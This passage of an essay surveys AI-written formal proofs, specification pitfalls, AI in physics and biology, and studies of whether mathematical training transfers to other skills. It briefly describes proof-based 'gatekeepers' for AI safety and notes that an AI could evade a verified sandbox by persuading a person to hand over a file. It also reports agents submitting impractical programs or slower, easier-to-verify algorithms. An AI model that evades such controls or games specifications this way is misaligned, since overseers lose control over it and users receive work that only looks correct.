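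*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on programs that are closer to ordinary software, because they have several modules that depend on one another. It gave agents 90 minutes for each of 43 projects. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Many of the specifications it missed depended on a few shared invariants that it never found. When agents got stuck, they usually kept working on the proof instead of rewriting the program to make it easier to verify.

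The difficulty is thus much the same as it was for the seL4 researchers, although these programs are far smaller. The best agent typically wrote about 65 lines of code per project and more than 1,000 lines of proof. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date.

High scores on existing systems can also mislead, because human experts have often done part of the work. In VeruSAGE-Bench, the agent has to supply one missing proof and can use the supporting lemmas (small theorems) that people wrote for the original system. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of these tasks at an average cost of $13.65 each. It also introduces a similar benchmark that removes the supporting lemmas step by step. As more lemmas were removed, success fell and costs rose for all three models tested.

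### A programming language in a weekend

De Moura describes a larger program that AI wrote and verified in early 2026. Over one weekend, ten AI agents built Radix, a small programming language, in about 7,400 lines of Lean. The code includes an interpreter, which runs Radix programs, and five optimisations that make them simpler or faster. The agents proved that each optimisation leaves a program's result unchanged. They proved 52 theorems in all, and de Moura says he didn't write a single line.

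At seL4's pace of roughly 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 7,400 lines would have taken one person about nine months. The comparison favors the AI agents, because Radix is a new design in a language made for proofs, while the seL4 researchers had to reason about C code that manipulates memory directly. Radix's theorems also depend on 16 rules that define what a Radix program does, and if any rule is wrong, the theorems describe the wrong language. Anyone who runs the interpreter also relies on Lean's compiler, which Lean's kernel doesn't check.

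A more useful example is zlib, a compression library used by a huge number of programs. A general-purpose AI system translated it from C into Lean, and the new version passed the library's tests. The system then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result gives back the original. De Moura says nobody expected this to be possible yet. However, the proof covers only the Lean version, so devices that run the C version won't benefit until somebody replaces it.

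### Who writes the specification?

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5's first attempt at writing a specification from an ordinary description was correct for 48% of problems, while its first attempt at a proof was correct for 14%. Repeated checking raised the score for proofs to 100%, but it can't do the same for specifications, because a checker can't verify that a specification matches what its author intended.

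The designers of seL4 spent about four person-months on its specification. Klein and colleagues admit that their proof doesn't guarantee that the kernel behaves as users expect, but they argue that the specification is easier to reason about than the C code because it is only a third as long and uses simpler concepts. This argument is good for seL4 but weaker for software such as a tax program, where the rules may be as long as the code.

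The empty list that passed as a sorted one is an extreme case of a specification that leaves something out. The zlib theorem also leaves something out. It would hold even if the "compressor" and "decompressor" both returned their input unchanged, although the tests rule this out.

Specifications also often omit running time. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. A program that calculates the 50th by calling itself to find the 49th and 48th, and so on, makes more than 40 billion calls, yet it meets any specification that covers only the answer. *P³* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes submit such impractical programs on VERINA and a similar benchmark, so its researchers added plain-language instructions about speed. In a few cases on Vero, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify.

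A specification can also assume too much. Suppose it requires a correct answer only for numbers that are greater than 10 and less than 5. No such number exists, so every program meets the specification, and the proof is trivial.

AI can help find these mistakes. The simplest method is to try the specification on examples. A specification for reversing digits should accept 321 as the answer for 123 and reject 320. Serbanuta and colleagues checked 658 of their 1,007 specifications this way, using the benchmark's own correct and altered answers. For the other 349, they relied on an AI agent's review. They found no errors, but experts had already reviewed the original specifications, and the task was only to restate them.

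Another method is to ask the AI system to prove that a specification is wrong. For example, a specification for a program that returns the largest number in a list might require that the answer be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. No program can satisfy this for an empty list, and an AI system can prove that in a few lines. Ye and colleagues built such a check into Vero, and it exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. On VERINA, the company Harmonic settled 183 tasks in 2025 but proved only 160 of them, according to Ganguly and colleagues' table, so the other 23 statements, or 12% of the benchmark, were false as written.

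Proving a specification false catches demands that are too strong. To catch one that is too weak, we can put a mistake into the program, for example by changing "less than" to "at most", and ask the AI system for a new proof. If it succeeds, the specification doesn't distinguish the correct program from the faulty one. Sometimes the change makes no real difference to the program, so a person has to check the result. This would have been far too expensive when each proof took a specialist weeks, but it is practical at a dollar per proof.

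Sometimes people can use an existing program as the specification instead of writing a separate one. De Moura wrote a three-line program that applies a function to every entry in a tree of data, then asked an AI system for a version that uses memory differently and a proof that both give the same results. The system wrote 70 lines of code and proof without further help. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents can do the same for parts of real applications, producing faster code with a proof that it matches the old code. But if the old program has a bug, the new one will have it too, because the proof only shows that the two match.

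Amazon uses both proof and testing to check Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. De Moura says Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean that is about a tenth the size of the production code in Rust. They prove theorems about the model, then run both versions on about 100 million random inputs every night to see whether they agree. This method gives weaker assurance than a proof about the Rust code, but the shorter model is easier for people to read.

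These methods work best when their mistakes are independent. If one AI system misunderstands a request and then writes the specification, the program and the tests, all three may be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Using a second model from another company might help, as might having a customer look at a few surprising examples, but neither guarantees that the specification is right.

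### Proofs about what an AI system will do

Some researchers want to use proof to make AI systems themselves safe. In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification, or put a limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

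Suppose an AI system drives a train at 30 metres per second and must never pass a red signal. The world model might include the assumption that the brakes slow the train by at least 0.7 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is then at most 30² / (2 × 0.7), or about 643 metres. If the system always starts braking 650 metres before a red signal, we can prove that the train will stop in time. But if wet leaves on the track reduce the braking to 0.3 metres per second every second, the train needs 1,500 metres to stop, and the proof no longer applies.

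The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only when its proposed action came with a suitable proof. Commercial models were improving so quickly that in late 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to fund a separate organisation to develop the AI part. It concentrated instead on mathematical tools that those models could use. At that point the programme had not produced a gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI system.

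Progress on proofs supports ARIA's decision but helps mainly with the verifier. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that the hard part is the world model. Programs run on machines built to follow exact rules, but nobody has such rules for a human body or a society. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of everything it might do inside a person.

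Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious without being complete. The railway could assume braking of only 0.3 and accept slower trains. It could also measure the grip of the rails and hand control to a simpler system whenever the measurements fall outside the range the proof covers. Engineers have long used such safety margins for bridges and aircraft. But I find no comparable margin for harms that nobody has thought to model, and the proposal is supposed to cover very capable AI systems in unfamiliar situations. The reply is therefore much stronger for trains and power grids than for an AI system that advises millions of people.

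A more modest plan is to verify the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the kernel that controls which files it can open. The seL4 proofs show that this is possible, and the specification mostly describes software rather than the outside world. The AI system could still get around the restriction, for example by persuading a person to send it a copy of a file it can't open.

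## Physics, chemistry and biology: how far proof is the limit

A proof that a train will stop in time applies to the real train only if the model of its brakes is accurate. Natural scientists have this problem with everything they study, because they don't know nature's rules in advance. Physicists can calculate from Newton's theory of gravity that starlight grazing the Sun bends by about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein calculated from general relativity that it bends by twice as much. Each result follows from its theory, so a proof assistant would accept both. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to find out which was right.

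Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses quantum gravity to argue that AI can't settle a question about nature by computation alone. Physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory, but no experimental evidence for choosing among them. An AI system could add another framework, perhaps a better one, but physicists would still need that evidence.

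### Calculation in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists often ask what a theory implies rather than whether it is true. That kind of question is close to mathematics. Answering it requires no apparatus, and other people can check the answer.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems answer such questions. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day. Most were variations on published work. One, for example, was to redo a calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime in four dimensions. GPT-6 Astra, working without hints, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its other answers had also seemed wrong until the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found mistakes.

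Each system took the test only once, and some specialists had used AI on their problems, so answers may have leaked. The graders checked only the final answers, not the reasoning. Still, these flaws are unlikely to explain a result of 49 out of 50. The physicist Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the mistaken solutions, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day. He says in Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra has a comment on nearly all of them.

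How much this speeds up physics depends on how much of physics is calculation. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that by the time he has something to calculate, he is about 95% done. By the bottleneck formula, even instant calculation would make his work only about 5% faster. Calculation must be a much larger share of the work for Harvard's Matthew Schwartz, who had 20 AI sessions running during his interview. (Anthropic gives Schwartz his computing time, and OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription.) Chandra and colleagues think the field as a whole is closer to Harlow's description, because somebody first has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. In their experience, AI systems choose uninteresting questions and are bad at switching to an easier problem when the first one proves too hard, though they say they haven't measured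 this.

Physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Understanding AI. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. Schwartz suspects that many of the new papers are sound despite being badly written, but nobody has time to read them all and find out. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic and drafted a physics paper within hours, which people then took weeks to check.

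### A formula for gluons

A result from February 2026 shows how people and AI can divide the work. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Each gluon has a property called helicity, either plus or minus. Physicists use a number called an amplitude to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter in a given way. A standard argument showed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has minus helicity.

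*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole in the argument that these amplitudes are zero. The argument depends on choosing a convenient reference direction, which is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a certain way, so in those cases the amplitude need not be zero. For four gluons, apart from some standard factors, it is half the sum of two terms that are each +1 or −1, so it can only be −1, 0 or 1. For six gluons there are 32 terms, and the formulas keep growing as more gluons are added.

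In one special region the answers looked much simpler. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a short formula for any number of gluons, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked the formula by hand, using an older step-by-step method and several conditions that any correct amplitude must meet. They credit AI with the formula and its proof, but not with finding the loophole. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent check. In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) extended it to a more symmetrical theory.

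No particle accelerator can measure these amplitudes directly, because they require momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. A proof could settle the question because it was about the structure of a theory. The case is also weak evidence that progress in formal mathematics speeds up physics, since the physicists checked the result without a proof assistant. At most, it shows that the model's mathematical skill carried over to physics, and the model may have learned the physics from physics papers instead.

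### What the Navier–Stokes result means for real fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations are a good test of whether missing proofs hold physics back, because weather forecasters and aircraft designers use them constantly. OpenAI's proof shows that a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that part of the fluid reaches infinite speed. Metz (2026) points out in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that, taken literally, this means water could spontaneously explode, though mathematicians and physicists don't believe it would.

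Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, whereas real fluids consist of molecules. George Karniadakis of Brown University worked out where this starts to matter for a vortex in air. Cumhuriyet's *Milenyum Ödülü Problemine yapay zeka imzası* reports that he put the limit at a width of about 70 nanometres, roughly the distance an air molecule travels before it hits another. A vortex that starts 1 centimetre wide and keeps halving in width passes this limit by the 18th halving. The equations then no longer describe it, but a blow-up requires the shrinking to continue without end.

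The prize problem also assumes that the fluid can't be compressed. Air moving near the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, compresses a great deal, so this assumption fails long before any speed becomes infinite.

Weather forecasts don't come near either limit. A global forecasting model typically divides the atmosphere into cells several kilometres across and uses approximate rules for anything smaller. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company specialising in turbulence, how the proof affects engineering. His short answer was "not much". Engineers already treated the equations as an approximation that works within certain limits. According to Cumhuriyet, the mathematician Charles Fefferman similarly said the equations were already known to be inadequate for very thin gases and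 for spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

The proof may still have indirect uses. Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech told Kovac that its methods could in principle give engineers new ideas, but nobody has named one yet.

Turbulence is the practical difficulty with fluids. By a standard estimate, a simulation that captures every eddy needs about Re^(9/4) grid points, where Re, the Reynolds number, measures a flow's momentum relative to its friction. For an airliner's wing, Re is at least 10 million, which gives about 6 × 10^15 points. No computer has enough memory for that, so engineers approximate the smaller eddies and test the design in a wind tunnel.

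### Where calculation could replace prototypes

The commenter who expected easier mathematics to replace prototypes didn't know which industries this would happen in. Beroz suggests aircraft manufacturing. He told Kovac that a new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of the time and money goes on prototypes and wind-tunnel tests, because "the software sucks". If calculation replaced all of that work, development would take about half as long. These figures are Beroz's own, and he has a reason to stress the problem because his company works on it.

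Better software would need a way to simulate turbulence that takes less computation and that engineers could trust. A theorem might help. If someone proved that a certain approximation never gets the drag on a wing wrong by more than 1%, engineers could skip some tests. The blow-up proof contains no such error bound, and an AI system might produce better approximations by learning from measurements instead.

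In optics, calculation has already replaced many prototypes, because physicists know the equations for light very well and can solve them much more easily than those for turbulence. A lens designer tries thousands of shapes on a computer before anyone grinds glass. Mario Krenn's group at the Max Planck Society used an algorithm to search for designs of gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny movements of mirrors with laser light. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* reports that some of the algorithm's designs outperform human ones. That comparison comes from simulations, and a real detector would also have to cope with imperfect mirrors and vibrating ground.

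Control engineering is a better candidate for proof itself. Suppose a machine has drifted a distance x from where it should be. Left alone, it drifts further at speed ax, and a controller pushes it back at speed 2x. Then

```
dx/dt = ax − 2x = (a − 2)x
```

so the error shrinks whenever a is less than 2. Engineers still have to measure the machine to find out whether a is below 2.

Such proofs are much harder for complicated machines, and engineers often rely on simulation. Google DeepMind trained an AI system in a simulator to control the magnets of a fusion reactor in Lausanne, and the system then controlled the plasma in the real reactor. Training in the simulator replaced a lot of trial and error on an expensive machine, but it did not prove that the plasma would stay stable.

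### Putting physics and chemistry into Lean

Scientists can also use proof software to check derivations. In 2024, Joseph Tooby-Smith started a Lean library for particle physics, which has since grown into PhysLean, a library for physics in general. Its contributors formalize definitions and results that many physicists use, such as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, so that others can build on them as mathematicians build on Mathlib.

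One benefit of formalizing questions would be agreement on conventions. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their 50 questions hadn't fully specified their conventions. In another group of linked problems, one AI system made an early sign error and carried it through the rest. A question written in Lean has to specify its conventions, and Lean's kernel would reject a derivation with the wrong sign.

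But physicists often work with ideas that nobody has fully defined. Richard Feynman's path integral, which adds up every way a quantum process could happen, has never had a complete mathematical definition (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026, *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*). According to He (2025), in *Mathematics*, the same is true of the quantum field theory behind the Standard Model of particle physics, even though its predictions match experiments to 19 significant digits (14 decimal places, according to Guevara and colleagues). Like Heaviside with his telegraph equations, particle physicists have got excellent answers without waiting for rigour. But a library like PhysLean can't formalize such a theory until someone defines it mathematically.

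Chemistry has theories that are easier to define. In 2024 Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County published Lean proofs of two theories of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface. The older one, by Irving Langmuir, imagines a surface with a fixed number of sites that hold one molecule each. Let θ be the fraction of sites that are full. Molecules land on the empty sites at a rate proportional to the pressure P, and leave the full ones at a constant rate. When the two processes balance, θ stops changing. A simplified version of the theorem looks like this:

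```
theorem langmuir (a d P θ : ℝ)
    (hd : d ≠ 0) (hs : d + a * P ≠ 0)
    (balance : a * P * (1 - θ) = d * θ) :
    θ = (a / d) * P / (1 + (a / d) * P)
```

Here a and d set the rates of landing and leaving, and the last line is Langmuir's formula. If a and d are equal, a pressure of 1 fills half the sites and a pressure of 9 fills 90% of them.

Josephson's group found that Lean made them state mathematical conditions that the original papers had left out. A typical one is `hd`, which rules out d = 0. If d were zero, molecules would never leave and the surface would fill up completely, so θ would be 1. But Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so the formula would give θ = 0.

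The second theory, known as BET after its three inventors, allows molecules to pile up in layers. Its derivation sums an infinite series, which only works below the pressure at which the gas turns to liquid. At 1.5 times that pressure, with typical values for the other constants, the final formula gives about minus two layers of gas on the surface. No chemist would use the formula there, so writing down the condition didn't correct any known mistake in practice. The condition would matter more for a program that applied the formula automatically.

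The kernel accepts `balance` as an assumption. It holds only if all the sites are alike and molecules do not interact with their neighbours, and neither condition is met on a rough material such as charcoal. Chemists discover this by measuring how much gas sticks to the material.

Applying a correct formula also involves judgement. Chemists use the BET equation to estimate the surface area of porous materials. In 2022, David Fairen-Jimenez's group at Cambridge reported that 61 laboratories given the same sets of measurements got widely different answers, largely because they chose different parts of the data to fit. Agreeing on a rule for that choice would have helped them far more than a proof of the equation.

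### Where the time goes in biology and materials science

In experimental science, Burtsev and colleagues write, automated researchers still have to mix reagents, culture cells, wait for reactions and deal with noisy data. Drug development has unusually good records of how long such work takes. The figures below are typical times that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010:

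| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Find compounds that act on a chosen target in the body | 1 |
| Improve the best ones | 3.5 |
| Test safety in the laboratory and in animals | 1 |
| Phase I: test safety in a small group of people | 1.5 |
| Phase II: look for a benefit in patients | 2.5 |
| Phase III: confirm it in large trials | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 |

Development takes 13.5 years in total. AI can help most directly with the first two stages, which take 4.5 years. If it made them instant, the other nine years would remain and development would be 1.5 times as fast. Progress in mathematics alone would have a smaller effect, since no stage consists of waiting for a theorem and chemists spend much of the 4.5 years making and testing compounds.

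Success rates matter as well as timing, because most drugs fail. In Paul's figures, only 34% of drugs that enter Phase II go on to Phase III. If better predictions raised this to 50%, companies would get almost 50% more drugs from the same number of Phase II trials. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* gives a Phase I success rate of 80–90% for AI-discovered drugs, well above the usual rate, but Phase I mainly tests safety. The study behind that figure found a Phase II success rate of around 40%, close to the industry's usual rate, though from only a few drugs.

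The same imbalance appears in materials science. According to the same essay, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to screen 32.6 million possible battery materials in about 80 hours. They picked 18 and, within nine months, had a working prototype that used 70% less lithium. Eighty hours is about 1% of nine months, so instant screening would hardly have made the prototype ready sooner.

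Robots may help with the slower steps, but identifying a product can be harder than making it. According to the essay, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley made 41 predicted materials in 17 days. Other chemists later examined the data and argued that many of the products were misidentified and that none were new materials.

### Scientists who disagree about the effect

In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) expects AI mathematics to speed up physics soon, but says that a lack of proofs is "almost never" the bottleneck in the biological and social sciences. This is one scientist's judgement, though it is consistent with the drug figures.

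Neuroskeptic also points out that an AI system can safely build on each small theorem that Lean accepts, whereas biologists can never be certain of their data. If an argument depends on ten experimental findings, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Even an AI system that reasons perfectly from them will often reach a false conclusion, and only more experiments can show which finding was wrong.

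In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) goes further and says the implications for other sciences are limited because those sciences begin with experiments. He compares mathematics to chess because both have formal rules. The comparison understates what AI has done in mathematics, where knowing the rules isn't enough to find a good idea. But his point about experiments doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. People had to notice electricity and build instruments to study it before anyone could write equations about it.

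Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more optimistic about biology. In an essay quoted in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He was less hopeful about particle physics, where he thought a shortage of accelerator data might hold back even a superintelligent researcher. If AI contributed mainly mathematics, one would expect particle physics to gain more than biology. But Amodei was imagining AI systems that plan and direct laboratory work, so if he is right about biology, theorems will have contributed little to that progress.

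### How AI learned to predict protein structures

Predicting the shapes of proteins, the best example of AI speeding up biology, didn't depend on proof either. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. The laws of physics that govern the folding have been known for about a century, and no theorem was missing, but calculating the shape directly from those laws takes far too much computing for most proteins.

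AlphaFold instead learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured and put in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It also compares versions of the same protein from different species. If the 85th amino acid is unusually small whenever the 20th is unusually large, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because the 85th has to make room for the 20th. Many such clues together narrow down the shape.

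Biologists could check predicted protein structures against measurements, without a proof. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest have given competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures were measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements for roughly two thirds of the proteins. Like a proof checker, the contest gave a clear result, but that result showed only that the method usually works. A biologist who needs to be certain about one protein still has to measure it.

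The archive's American managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, or around $17 billion for all 170,000. Biologists had collected them mostly to answer other questions. For many problems, such as predicting a drug's rare side effects in people, no comparable archive exists, and somebody would have to collect the data before an AI system could learn from it.

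## Experiments on whether mathematical skill carries over to other tasks

AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures only because biologists had spent decades measuring them. In mathematics, a computer can check as many answers as an AI system can write, so the system doesn't need an archive like that. If training on mathematics also made the system better at programming, medicine or planning experiments, it would partly make up for the data those fields lack. Researchers can test this by training a model on mathematics and measuring its performance on other tasks.

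### How a model learns from marked answers

Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then works much as it does with a proof checker, except that a short program awards 1 point if the final answer matches a known one and 0 if it doesn't.

A common way to learn from these points is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution is 1.73 standard deviations above the average and each wrong one is 0.58 below it. Training makes the words of the right solutions slightly more likely and the words of the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these distances. A pointless remark in a right solution also becomes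 more likely, because the program marks only the final answer. Such remarks turn up in wrong solutions too, so the effects roughly cancel over many problems.

If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* how they chose 92,000 problems for a training set called Guru. They had a weak model and a strong model attempt each candidate 16 times, then discarded problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times and those that the strong model never solved.

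The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate complete solutions, usually from a stronger model. This training makes every word of the solutions more likely, including phrasing that has nothing to do with the mathematics.

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model on mathematics alone and compare its scores on tests of other subjects before and after the training. To tell whether mathematics caused any change, they also need to give another copy of the model the same amount of training on something else.

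### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. In most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. Regardless of size, models tuned by reinforcement learning did better in other subjects than models trained to imitate solutions. But the models also differed in their training data and in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison.

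They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and a collection of mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model, filtered so that all of them reached the right answer. Another copy had reinforcement learning, with only the right answers to go by. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
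|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but it made the model worse at programming, medicine and especially following instructions. In one test, both copies of the model were asked to write an email telling the boss that the writer was quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. Huan and colleagues looked for tokens (words or parts of words) that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the reinforcement-learning copy's email and 158 in the imitation copy's, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and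 many instances of "Wait". The imitation copy had apparently picked up a habit of thinking aloud from the worked solutions, and it did so even in an email. Reinforcement learning disturbs a model less because it strengthens things the model already writes.

The gains in science and programming are substantial, but the average gain depends heavily on the planning test, ACPBench. The reinforcement-learning copy's average score on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests rose from 30 to 51. (The paper prints 60, but the individual scores average 51.) About two thirds of that increase comes from ACPBench, where both kinds of training raised the model's score from 11% to well over 60%. Perhaps mathematics taught the model to plan, but it seems at least as likely that the base model had trouble giving a usable answer on this test, and that almost any further training would have fixed that.

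Huan and colleagues summarise carry-over with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report about 80% for the reinforcement-learning copy, but we get about 15% if we leave out ACPBench. The index also becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. It reaches 741% for a second imitation copy, whose AIME score rose only from 13 to 16. The individual scores are therefore a better guide to carry-over than the index.

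### Comparing mathematics with other training

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would gain as much from practice at something other than mathematics, a comparison that Huan's group had left out. They trained copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same training procedure. One copy solved competition mathematics problems, and a program marked its answers. Another replied to ordinary chat requests without seeing any reference answers, and a reward model (a separate AI model trained to predict which replies people prefer) scored its replies.

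| Test | Before training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

On HumanEval, the mathematics copy scored 0.6 points higher than the chat copy, a difference of one problem out of 164. It had gained 24.4 points over its starting point, which would have looked like impressive carry-over without the chat copy for comparison. Its 4.7-point lead over the chat copy on MBPP is more convincing. In science, it gained nothing and scored below the chat copy.

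The comparison suggests that most of the apparent carry-over from mathematics to programming comes from further training of any reasonable kind, though it involves only one small model, and the chat requests cover many subjects and may include some programming. Even in mathematics, the chat copy scored within a point of the mathematics copy on MATH500. The mathematics copy had a clearer advantage on the harder AIME problems, with 14.3% against 11.7%.

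Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found something similar with the same base model. They trained separate copies on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems for each. The logic problems were about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she must be a knave, because a knight couldn't truthfully say that. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob must be a knight. Training on these problems raised the model's MATH500 score by 24 points, nearly as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics.

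The reverse effect was much weaker. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on knights and knaves puzzles from 21% to 30%, whereas training on those puzzles raised it to 98%. On the other puzzles, training on mathematics raised the score from 2% to 6%.

Training on mathematics raised the GPQA score from 11% to 20%, but this gain is hard to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Yin and colleagues measured the same base model at 43% on a GPQA test. The low scores are therefore probably due to answers in a form that the marking program couldn't read, rather than a lack of knowledge, and training probably fixed some of those answers.

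Format can't explain all of the improvement, though. Yin's group sorted the mathematics copy's mistakes on MATH500 and found that reasoning errors had fallen from 26.6% to 19.6%, while correct answers in the wrong format had been rare from the start.

### What the model already knew

If training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles improves a model's algebra, the model must have already learned a good deal of algebra. Base models are pretrained on enormous amounts of mathematics, and a little practice at almost any task may be enough to make them use it.

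Cheng and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science whichever subject they practised. They improved very little at logic, predicting what a program will do, or answering questions about tables unless they practised that subject. They had probably seen far less of these last three subjects in pretraining.

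The researchers also cite earlier work in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the knowledge. The effect was strong in Alibaba's Qwen models and much weaker in other families. This complicates this line of research, because all four studies above used Qwen models for their main experiments.

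One way to test whether training taught a model a new skill is to give the base model more attempts. A model that solves a certain problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts, so it already has the ability even though it usually fails on a single attempt. When Cheng's group gave their 7-billion-parameter base model 64 attempts at each AIME problem, it caught up with the version trained on all six subjects. Training had made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve.

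Zebra puzzles gave a different result. These puzzles give clues such as "the baker lives next to the blue house" and ask who lives where. The trained models solved puzzles that the base models did not solve even with many attempts, so they had probably learned something new. But their training had included zebra puzzles. Two other 32-billion-parameter models, trained mainly on mathematics, scored about 1% on the puzzles, compared with 45% for the Guru model. One of the two scored 48% on AIME problems, against the Guru model's 35%, so its skill at competition mathematics did not carry over to zebra puzzles.

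Training on mathematics can also damage other skills. Cheng and colleagues found that training on only the harder mathematics problems, rather than on all of them, raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Scores on a more difficult programming test hardly changed. Yang's group found that the order of subjects matters. A model trained on science scored 38% on GPQA, but further training on mathematics reduced this to 25%, the level of guessing. When mathematics came first and science second, the model scored 41%.

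### Training on proofs and counterexamples

All these models learned from numerical answers or other final results. Skills learned from formal proof might carry over better, because a checker verifies every step and a lucky guess isn't rewarded. Fewer experiments have tested this, and the closest ones test models on subjects close to the training material.

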